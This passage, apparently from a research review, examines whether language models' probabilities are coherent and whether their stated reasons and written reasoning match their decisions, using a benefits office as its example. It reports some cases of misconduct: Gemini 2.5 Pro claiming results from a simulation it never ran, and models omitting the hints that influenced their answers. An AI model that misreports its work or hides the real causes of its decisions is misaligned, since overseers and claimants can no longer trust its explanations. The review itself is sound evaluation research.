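Counting failures treats a gap of 11 points the same as a gap of 60. Andrews and Sarkar measured the size of contradictions by arbitrage profit, the largest gain a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. They name *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* by Paleka and colleagues (2025) as the closest earlier work. That paper checked forecasts for selected kinds of contradiction, such as probabilities for an event and its complement that don't add up to one, and found that more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar instead looked for every contradiction that a given set of questions could reveal.

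The experiment used 50 trading days in late 2025 and two stocks for each day, which gave 100 "stock-days". A model received an unnamed stock's last 60 daily returns and gave the probability that the next return would fall in each of four ranges, or in any combination of them, for 14 questions in total. Each question went to a separate session, as if from a different user. Across all its variations, the experiment collected 365,100 answers.

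Among the 15 models, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Since the profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set, making Mistral's answers coherent would on average require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B, a change of 0.2 points would be enough. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than several newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the researchers used each provider's default reasoning settings, which may have affected the ranking.

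The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, probably because the next day's return is mostly luck and even an excellent forecaster would score badly. The rankings by coherence and accuracy still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar could statistically separate 101 of the 105 pairs of models by coherence, but only 32 by accuracy. An office that wants to compare models on cases with uncertain outcomes might therefore learn more, and sooner, from a coherence test.

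The researchers then varied the questions, using only GPT-OSS-120B. Contradictions grew when the answers constrained each other more. Adding 16 questions about both stocks together raised the profit by 0.0024, which is more than the original profit. Even with the number of questions fixed, the profit was higher for sets that included all the parts of some larger event, so the number of questions was not the only cause.

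Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence more. It rose significantly when the person requesting the forecast mentioned having had coffee that morning, and also when they mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came when the person said "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" or reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling probably had this effect because it pulls the answer towards 70% whether the question is about an event or its opposite. This result is a particular concern for the benefits office because claimants' letters are full of hopes, worries and stray numbers.

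Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count them itself made them much less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company. Averaging five answers to the same question improved coherence only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. Most of the contradictions came up every time, so the office could not remove them by asking again.

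### One conversation or several

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the arbitrage profit fell almost to zero. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar effect with questions about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes. They wrote 30 sets of related questions and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen 2.5. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, nearly every model broke each of the three rules in more than half of the sets. When they were asked in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 in one of the 30.

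Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no way to carry their beliefs from one conversation to the next. That fits the data, but the models' coherence within a conversation may only reflect arithmetic. If a model has just written 70% for an event, it can get 30% for the complement by subtraction, without looking at the evidence again. If the first estimate is poor, the second will be equally poor. Coherence within a conversation is therefore weaker evidence of sound judgement than coherence between conversations, where the model has to arrive at matching numbers independently.

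Researchers disagree about whether a contradiction between separate conversations counts against a model. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls create separate contexts, and that the laws of probability alone don't force the answers to agree. Matta and colleagues reply that the laws still apply when someone is asked about rain in one conversation and about rain and cold in another, because both answers are about the same world. For a decision system, the second view seems right, because the claimant's file is the same in both conversations and the office needs one probability to compare with its cut-off.

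### Probabilities that depend on an unknown fact

Real decisions often turn on facts that the file doesn't settle. Suppose the office doesn't know whether the employer who wrote a claimant's letter is reliable. The probability that she is eligible should then be the average of two probabilities, one assuming that the employer is reliable and the other that he isn't, weighted by how likely each is. This is the law of total probability. In general, if z stands for the possible states of the unknown fact,

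P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z)

where P(X | z) is the probability of X given z. A model that breaks this law gives one answer when asked directly and another when someone splits the question into steps.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether the probabilities given by seven recent models obey the law of total probability. In one case, three news sources had reported on whether a textile plant would close. Careful sources were right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model had to judge from their track records which were which. The correct probability that one source, a gazette, was careful was 25.8%. The plant had an 11.4% chance of closing if the gazette was careful and a 37.4% chance if it was careless, so the overall chance was 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. The model was asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call. Other cases involved mechanical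 faults, tables of counts, and claims with several parts. Some cases gave every number, while others used only words such as "usually".

Potash used log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), to measure the gap between the direct answer and the one implied by the steps. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three wordings to separate two problems. If the gap is positive with one wording and negative with another, the answers are unstable, but averaging over wordings would help. If the gap stays on the same side of zero, the model's judgements are inconsistent, and asking again won't fix them. The table gives the results for the 90 cases with an inferred fact, with the persistent part of the gap and the noise estimated from the reworded cases.

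| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

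(The persistent part can exceed the average gap because Potash calculated it from squares, which give large gaps more weight.)

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average, which is good enough for most purposes. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but more of Gemini's was persistent. The estimates of the persistent part are rough because they come from only 57 cases. Potash could confirm that it was above zero only for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, at a low level, GPT-6.1 Sol. The persistent part also varied in size and direction from case to case, so an office couldn't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

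The type of case mattered at least as much as the model. When the made-up cases supplied every number, all seven models were almost perfectly coherent. The models did worst on claims with several parts and evidence described only in words. On these, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku, enough to turn 50% into 69%, and 0.64 for Gemini, but only 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.23 for Opus 5.5. A benefit claim, with its letters and irregular payslips, is more like these cases than the ones that supplied every number.

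Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, but the models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that led to more reasoning did not change the size of the gaps.

In every model, direct answers tended to be further from the truth when the gap was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, but the office could still use a large gap as a reason to refer a claim to a caseworker.

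A gap between a model's two estimates did not show which one was more accurate. When the estimates clearly disagreed, the one built from steps was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Even when they nearly agreed, the direct answers were off by an average of 0.2 to 0.4 in log-odds, or 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%, although part of this difference reflects different readings of words like "usually".

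### Updating on new evidence

A model may also need to revise a probability, for instance when a claimant sends in another payslip. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models revise probabilities this way, using an invented science in which a model had to identify a protein from experiments. The prompt gave all the relevant probabilities, so there was a single correct answer after each experiment. They also had models play Twenty Questions about animals, and compared the models' final probabilities with those implied by the models' own judgements about each question.

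Without a reasoning mode, all five models ended up giving the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came very close to the exact answer in the protein task, and the largest version of Gemma 4 matched the ideal reasoner throughout. Reasoning also helped in Twenty Questions, but not as much.

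A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using reasoning alone, recognised this but reported the results of a simulation it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a real simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. If the office's model gives a probability that depends on a complicated calculation, the office should check that the calculation was actually performed.

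Models seem to handle evidence without numbers less well. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave five models evidence that grew steadily stronger in one direction, so the probability should have moved in that direction at each step. It moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of the tests, depending on the model. This is less clearly an error than breaking a law of probability, because someone could interpret a piece of evidence differently from the people who wrote the test. But the office would struggle to defend a model that lowered its estimate of a claimant's chances after she sent in a document that supported her claim.

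### Answers too certain to contradict each other

A model can appear coherent because it is almost certain of everything. Matta and colleagues tested Qwen-30B, a mid-sized open reasoning model, on two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country where this author was born?" They say the model should be no more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step when told the country. They also multiplied the model's confidence in the first step by its confidence in the second and compared the product with its confidence in the whole.

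When the model wrote its confidence as a number, it gave close to 100% for nearly everything. This made it seem consistent, since 1 × 1 = 1. It broke the first rule on only 4.9% of the questions, and the product was off by an average of only 0.06. A different test revealed the inconsistency. The researchers asked the model 1,500 factual questions 16 times each, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and added up its confidence across the groups. The total should be 100%, but it was off by an average of about 500 percentage points, because the model often gave several different answers to a question and was nearly sure of each one.

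Repeated sampling gave less extreme confidence, and with this method the model broke the first rule on 31% of the questions. Five other models, tested on fewer questions, broke it on 14% to 40%. Matta and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models themselves are incoherent, but that conclusion has two problems.

The first is chance, because they estimated each confidence from only 16 answers and their formula counts any drop as a violation. Suppose a model would give its usual answer to each question 90% of the time, which the rule allows. If the two sets of 16 answers are independent, the first set will still show more agreement than the second about 38% of the time.

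A more basic problem is that a model can break the rule without contradicting itself. A model that is wrongly certain the author was born in France might answer "Paris" every time, but answer "Ouagadougou" only 80% of the time when told that the country is Burkina Faso. Its confidence is higher for the whole question than for the second step, but the two answers are about different countries, and probability theory doesn't require the model to be more certain of either one. Matta and colleagues' rule holds only when the model's answer to the whole question relies on the correct first step. The 31% therefore includes chance results and ordinary mistakes as well as real contradictions. The sums of around 600% are much stronger evidence of contradiction.

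The same researchers looked at whether changes that improve calibration also improve coherence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of answers, reduced the calibration error of a large Llama model from 0.365 to 0.325. But the average error on the product rule grew by 15%, and AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.50, so confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Taking 16 samples instead of 4 reduced the calibration error by 22% in a group of six models, but their confidence differed more between paraphrases of the same question.

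Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. In a small Llama model, it cut the calibration error by 22% and the product rule's error by 41%, which doesn't fit the abstract's statement that such changes leave contradictions unchanged. But the model's confidence still differed by about 49 percentage points between paraphrases, compared with about 50 without step-by-step reasoning.

### Which rules the strongest models follow

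The simplest rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, and several recent models follow it closely. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5 with people on the same kinds of judgement. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, describe GPT-5 as following the rule almost perfectly in that study. In Potash's tests, all seven models' probabilities for a complete set of alternatives typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. The numbers that models attach to opposite words, such as "likely" and "unlikely", also add up to closer to 100% than people's do, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

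This success is not universal. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability of success and of failure in 60 everyday situations, such as someone taking an exam. GPT-5.4's two answers added up to 110% on average, Gemini Pro 3.1's to 104% and Claude Opus 4.6's to 95%. A sum above 100% shows only that a model gives too high a probability to whatever it is asked about. Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism, but this seems wrong, since swapping the two probabilities would leave the sum the same. When the question stated the actual success rate, the average error disappeared in every model.

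The results also depend on how the probabilities are read from the model. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether each of 480 labels applied to a text and whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 12 points when the model wrote them out, and by 29 points when they were taken from its token probabilities. For Jev, a model built to output probabilities, the average difference was 6 points. In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities were below 50% for both the statement and its negation, so a rule that accepts anything above 50% would have rejected both.

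Recent models also rarely rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone. The five models that Cho and Koshiyama tested for this had error rates between 0% and 10%. A model can follow rules like this one by comparing two simple questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke this rule in 0.5% of the tests across ten languages, but as evidence accumulated, its probabilities still moved in the wrong direction about as often as the other models' did.

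So the strongest models will probably follow the rules for negation and simple combinations when the prompt supplies the relevant numbers, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 mostly follow the law of total probability too. The strongest models are less reliable when they have to estimate a number from a description, especially if several such estimates must agree across separate calls. An office can reduce the risk by having the model extract hours and pay as figures and leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software. This method doesn't help with judgements that have no formula, such as whether an employer's letter is credible.

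### What the answers can't settle

When a model's probabilities contradict each other, the model may have inconsistent beliefs, if it has beliefs at all, or the readout may distort consistent ones. Li and colleagues more than halved the error by changing only the readout, which makes the second explanation plausible for some of the failures. Researchers can also try to bypass the model's answers. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained small classifiers to estimate from the internal activity of 12 open models whether each model treated a statement as true, false or neither. The resulting probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but typical adjustments of 0.015 to 0.062 would have made them so.

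This might mean that the models are more coherent inside than their answers suggest. But Dies and colleagues trained the classifiers on statements already labelled as true, false or neither, so some of the coherence may come from that training. The statements were also mostly about matters of fact, such as which country a city is in, so the result may not hold for a model's estimates of next year's income. In any case, the benefits office acts on the model's answer, so a more consistent probability inside the model doesn't help a claimant.

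All of these tests also assume that the stated probabilities guide what the model does. The benefits office ensures this by applying a fixed rule to the probability. If the office instead let the model choose whether to approve, refuse or refer a claim, the model could state coherent probabilities and then make choices that don't fit them.

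## Tests that compare what a model says with what it chooses

If the benefits office lets the model decide claims itself, the model can still write a probability and a statement of reasons for the file, and a claimant will naturally read these as an explanation of how the model reached its decision. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has anything like a belief that such statements could match.

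### Whether a model has beliefs to report

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject some sceptics' argument that an LLM can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. They say this confuses the goal of a model's training with the means the model uses to reach it. Natural selection favours reproduction, not truth, yet people track the truth at least some of the time as a by-product. A model might likewise keep track of which claims are true because this helps it predict text.

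Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any model does this. They propose four conditions that something inside a model should meet before anyone calls it a belief, each of them a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: it should be mostly right on settled questions that the model ought to know about. Otherwise it can't help to explain why the model performs well.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, and stay the same when someone rewords the claim.
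- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it when producing text. If a researcher edits the model's internal activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, its advice for a rainy day should get worse.

No single condition is enough. Other researchers had trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. It was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had learned to detect something that coincided with truth only in the original examples. Coherence has a similar weakness, because a model's record of what most Westerners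 believe could also be fairly coherent.

Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that LLMs have degrees of belief. The probes show that a model's internal activity carries information about truth, but that information need not function as a belief, and a belief need not come with a degree of confidence. They also doubt that any of the three readouts described earlier would detect such degrees if they existed. For example, if a model's token probabilities are 70% for "Yes" and 12% for "probably", it seems reasonable to add the probabilities of "sure" and "absolutely" to the "Yes" total. But "probably" itself expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine that with its 12% probability.

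Another tradition, common in economics, defines an agent's degrees of belief as the probabilities that best account for its choices. Herrmann and Levinstein thought in 2024 that LLMs offered little evidence for this approach to use, because they only produced text and no one could pay them for accurate forecasts. Since then, developers have increasingly used models as agents that make decisions. The behavioural approach also suits the benefits office, which has the model's probabilities and decisions on file but may have no access to its internal activity.

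### From a stated probability to a choice

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to medical diagnosis. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation about the same patient, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Separate conversations kept the model from adjusting one answer to fit the other. They then tested whether a rational agent who believed the stated probabilities could have made those choices.

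A rational agent here is one that picks the action with the highest expected utility. If p is its probability that the patient is ill, the value of action a is

p × u(a, ill) + (1 − p) × u(a, healthy) + noise

where u(a, ill) is how good or bad the agent considers action a if the patient is ill, and u(a, healthy) the same if the patient is healthy. The noise allows for occasional odd choices. Yamin and colleagues make no assumption about which results the agent prefers, so it might fear a missed illness far more than a false alarm. They also allow it to exaggerate or play down probabilities in a consistent way, as people often do.

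In this formula, the patient's details affect the choice only through p, so among patients with the same p, the choice should be unrelated to who is really ill. Suppose the benefits office's model gives each of 100 claimants a 60% chance of being eligible, and 60 of them are. If an agent guided only by the 60% approved half of the claims, it would approve about half of the eligible claimants and about half of the ineligible ones. An agent that approves 45 of the 60 eligible claimants and 5 of the 40 ineligible ones is using information about eligibility that the 60% doesn't reflect. Different utilities can't explain this. They would change how many claims the agent approves, but not which ones, because all 100 claimants have the same p.

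This argument assumes that the utilities are the same in every case. But an agent might be more lenient towards parents, and parents might be eligible more often. Its approvals would then go mostly to eligible people even if it sincerely believed each person had a 60% chance of being eligible. To allow for this, Yamin and colleagues repeated the test with the patient's details included.

The second test checks whether choices move in one direction as the probability of illness rises. The difference in expected utility between two actions is linear in that probability, so a higher probability should always make the model more likely to choose "ill" relative to "healthy". The odds of choosing either answer over deferring should also move in one direction. With three actions, these predictions also require that the availability of one action doesn't change the relative odds of the other two.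 The third test checks whether the model uses the same belief in different tasks. The researchers told the model that they would score its probability by squared error or by absolute error, and checked whether the probability changed.

Failing these tests can count against the claim that a model believes the probabilities it states, but passing them doesn't confirm it. For example, a model that gave random probabilities and made random choices would pass the first test without believing anything.

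### How far the choices depart from the probabilities

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at its highest and lowest levels of reasoning effort. Newer models have since superseded all three. Two of the four medical settings used patient records, one for heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used probability models of feverish and crying children, built by a pediatric specialist. Each language model judged 200 cases five times in each setting.

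All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test on a statistical measure of dependence. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted each choice from the stated probability, then added the true diagnosis and measured how much the prediction improved. The table shows these results and those of the other two tests.

| Model | Improvement from adding the true diagnosis, across four settings | Settings where a choice involving deferral moved the wrong way | Average change when told of a squared-error score | Normal variation between repeated answers |
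|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.2% to 11.5% | 0 of 4 | 7 points | 9 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.8% to 16.4% | 2 of 4 | 11 points | 11 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.4% to 22.8% | 3 of 4 | 9 points | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.6% to 12.3% | 3 of 4 | 22 points | 10 points |

The improvement was clearly above zero in 12 of the 16 combinations. It was also above zero in 12 after the researchers included the patient's details, though in one of these it was only 0.01%. The two measures sometimes give different results. For Llama on crying children, the estimated dependence was the highest of all, but adding the true diagnosis barely improved the prediction. Yamin and colleagues describe the departures as mild for many models and tasks, and the prediction results support this description better than the claim that all 16 combinations failed.

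Some of the failures may come from noise in the stated probability, which typically varied by about 10 percentage points when a model judged the same case repeatedly. If that probability is a noisy estimate of something steadier inside the model, a choice the model makes separately will carry some information that the estimate lost. Averaging several answers would then remove part of the problem. But an office that acts on a single answer loses the information whatever the cause.

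When the models chose between "ill" and "healthy", their choices moved in the right direction in every case except Llama on diabetes. Violations were more common in decisions about whether to defer, occurring in half of the combinations. In the benefits office, deferring means referring a claim to a caseworker, so a model with this fault might approve claims it puts at 70% but refer claims it puts at 80%.

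In the third test, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers no more than they normally did between runs. The announced score was absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, so answering 0% or 100% would have given the best expected score. The result is ambiguous because the models may have been reporting a steady estimate regardless of the incentive, or they may have ignored the instruction. Changing the decision that depends on the probability would be a stronger test than changing the announced score.

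The models whose choices best fitted their probabilities were not consistently better at following the law of total probability, so the coherence tests in the previous section can't replace these tests. The results also give the office a reason to question its fixed rule, which wastes evidence if the model's own choices separate eligible from ineligible claimants better than its stated probability does. Letting the model choose would use that evidence, but the probability on file would no longer explain the decision.

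### From a stated reason to a choice

A statement of reasons usually names the fact that mattered most. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) checked such statements against the pattern of a model's earlier choices. In one task, models compared pairs of drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug was better on everything. The model had to choose the drug that would help patients most over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. Other versions of the task used public policies and software. The study tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models with 14 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning.

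For each model and subject, they fitted a logistic regression to the model's choices on 400 pairs:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + Σ_f β_f d_f

Here d_f is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. The product β_f d_f is the attribute's contribution. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they tie on all other attributes. Efficacy contributes 0.9 in favour of A and safety contributes 1.6 in favour of B, so the formula gives B a 67% chance of being chosen. In Freedman and Toni's terms, safety is the driver of this choice, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

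On 100 new pairs, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices, so the models were following a fairly stable pattern. But the attribute a model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. Asking the model in a fresh conversation to score each attribute's importance gave almost the same result, 61.3%. When the researchers replaced durability with "packaging symmetry", which has nothing to do with patients' health, the models named it in only 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

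Some of the 39% of stated reasons that did not match the formula may still be true, because the formula is itself a reconstruction, as Freedman and Toni stress. The 61% agreement also compares the named attribute with the one that best supports the *predicted* choice. In the fifth of cases where the prediction was wrong, that attribute supports the option the model rejected, so a true reason could hardly match it. If none of those cases matched, the agreement in the remaining cases was about 76%. Many of the other mismatches occurred where the top two attributes contributed almost equally. When the named attribute is compared with the one that best supports the actual choice, the disagreement was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

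Freedman and Toni also tested the reconstruction directly, using 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one driving its choice. Removing the information about the driving attribute changed the choice in 59% of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36%. The formula was therefore the better guide to what the model would do, but the named attributes often had some influence too.

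Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning. Reasoning raised agreement in every subject for three of the four models and lowered it for the fourth, Ministral. These were small models making artificial choices, but the method would also work on real decisions. The benefits office could fit a similar formula to its model's past decisions and compare the result with the reasons in its letters.

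### Whether written reasoning leaves out a cause

Many recent models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may not fully explain the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used the technique. They found that 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the written steps reflect the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

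Barez and colleagues argue that the steps are a faithful explanation only if each step makes a difference to the answer, the answer actually comes from the steps, and the text includes every important cause. They also list soundness, or valid reasoning, as a condition, but this is doubtful because, as they concede, a model can reason badly, and a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound.

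*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models leave out causes of their answers. Young planted hints toward wrong answers in 498 multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning of 12 open models mentioned them. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another said the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and others presented it as coming from an answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, and models did so 10,276 times.

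A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. It also varied greatly with the type of hint. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained through unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

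A benefit claim can contain hints of the last two kinds. The file may show that the office refused the claimant last year, or include a caseworker's note that she is "probably over the limit". If the model behaves as it did in Young's tests, these are the influences its reasoning is most likely to omit.

The exact rates depend heavily on the method. A second classifier, which relied partly on keywords, put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor at 97.3%. The rates probably differ because a model can mention the professor without admitting that his opinion determined its answer. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, and Young suggests that his more explicit hints partly explain the increase. The evidence supports the conclusion that models often omit real influences, but it doesn't provide a rate the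 office could apply to its own letters.

The models also acknowledged the hint far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the influenced cases had an acknowledgement in the reasoning, but only 28.6% had one in the answer that a user would see. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the model to select one answer, so it had little reason to discuss the hint again. Either way, a claimant who receives only the final text would miss most of the acknowledgements.

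### Whether the written steps do any work

A chain of thought can also fail by containing steps that make no difference to the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and recorded how often the answer changed. The table shows some of their results for judging whether a review is positive or negative and for solving school maths problems.

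| Model | Answers changed, reviews | Answers changed, maths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 10.9% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three modes of reasoning in models. In genuine reasoning, individual steps matter. In scaffolding, reasoning makes the answers more accurate, but no particular step matters. In decoration, no step matters and the reasoning doesn't make the answers more accurate. They attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers on reasoning problems, rather than to simply letting a model write at length before it answers.

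The evidence for these conclusions is weaker than it looks in the table. A low percentage may only mean that the reasoning is repetitive. If either of two steps is enough to settle the answer, removing one leaves the other, so neither appears necessary. Two such steps are enough to produce a score of zero, although Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require about 1,000 independent routes to the answer. In their own tests, a single step from GPT-5.4 was enough to recover its answer to a review 98% of the time.

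The highest percentages may be inflated for a different reason. When o4-mini saw only one of its steps, it gave its original answer to a review in 1.6% of cases, although guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. Many of these runs probably produced no readable answer, and the same fault would inflate the number of changed answers in the table. Without reasoning, Kimi K2.5 classified 3% of reviews correctly, also far below guessing, although the researchers tried three prompt formats to rule out this kind of problem.

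The claim about training is also weakly supported. Basu and Chakraborty say that xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode and that they inferred the training from the model's behaviour, but that behaviour is what the training was supposed to explain. They list GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, while Young lists it as trained by reinforcement learning. It also acknowledged hints at the second-highest rate in Young's tests, even though removing its reasoning steps hardly ever changed its answers. A model's reasoning can therefore do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another.

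Their most useful result for the benefits office comes from invented tasks in which they controlled the evidence. When a review contained one clear clue, removing a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When the clues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", the rate rose to 35%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 8% to 28%. Steps seem to matter more when a model has to weigh conflicting evidence.

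Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern by altering steps instead of removing them. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, inserted a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the mistake, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. Deleting the later steps partly solves the repetition problem, because the model can't read the right result there.

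Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, followed the mistake in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. On the school maths, it ignored the mistake 94.5% of the time, as if it did not need the step. The mistakes in the maths problems were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other tests were mostly false statements. Jia and Mu therefore also used the same kind of mistake on easy and hard tasks. Wrong numbers in difficult arithmetic misled the model in 64.5% of cases. Difficulty explained far more of the variation than the kind of mistake did.

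The pattern also appeared in a small Llama model. It was weaker in a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which followed fewer mistakes of any kind, so current reasoning models may also catch more of them. Difficulty in these tests is relative to the model, and more routine benefit claims will be easy for stronger models. If the pattern holds for those models, more of their reasoning on such claims will be unnecessary.

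### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Barez and colleagues discuss several more favourable views of written reasoning, which these results don't rule out. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve in one go, the written steps are part of the computation. The model has to put an intermediate result in the text to use it later, so a reader can see it too. Written reasoning can also be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete, since a monitor only needs to find some sign of bad behaviour.

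Barez and colleagues accept both points but say that researchers have to establish them task by task. This seems right. Even on hard tasks, where the written steps are more likely to influence the answer, they may not be the only influence. A model might actually use its written steps to work through a claimant's irregular shifts and still lean towards refusal because of last year's decision. Tests that alter the steps can't detect this, and a simple-looking chain of arithmetic doesn't reveal it either.

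Another defence is that people rationalise too, and no one demands that a caseworker's stated reasons match what happened in her brain. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical work, others can question people and check their answers against documents and licences, that training can inadvertently teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The first reply has less force in the benefits office, where a reviewer can check the model's reasons against the same payslips. But the office would run one model on every claim, so a hidden influence on the model could affect every decision, rather than only those of one caseworker.

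### Reasons that a claimant can use

A statement of reasons can justify a decision without explaining how the model reached it. Suppose a letter refuses a claim because the claimant works 30 hours a week at $14 an hour, which makes $21,840 a year, and the limit is $20,000. She can check the hours, the pay, the multiplication and the limit. If they are all correct, the refusal is right, even if the model had settled on it before writing the reasons. On easy claims like this, reasoning that played no part in the decision does little harm as long as someone can check it.

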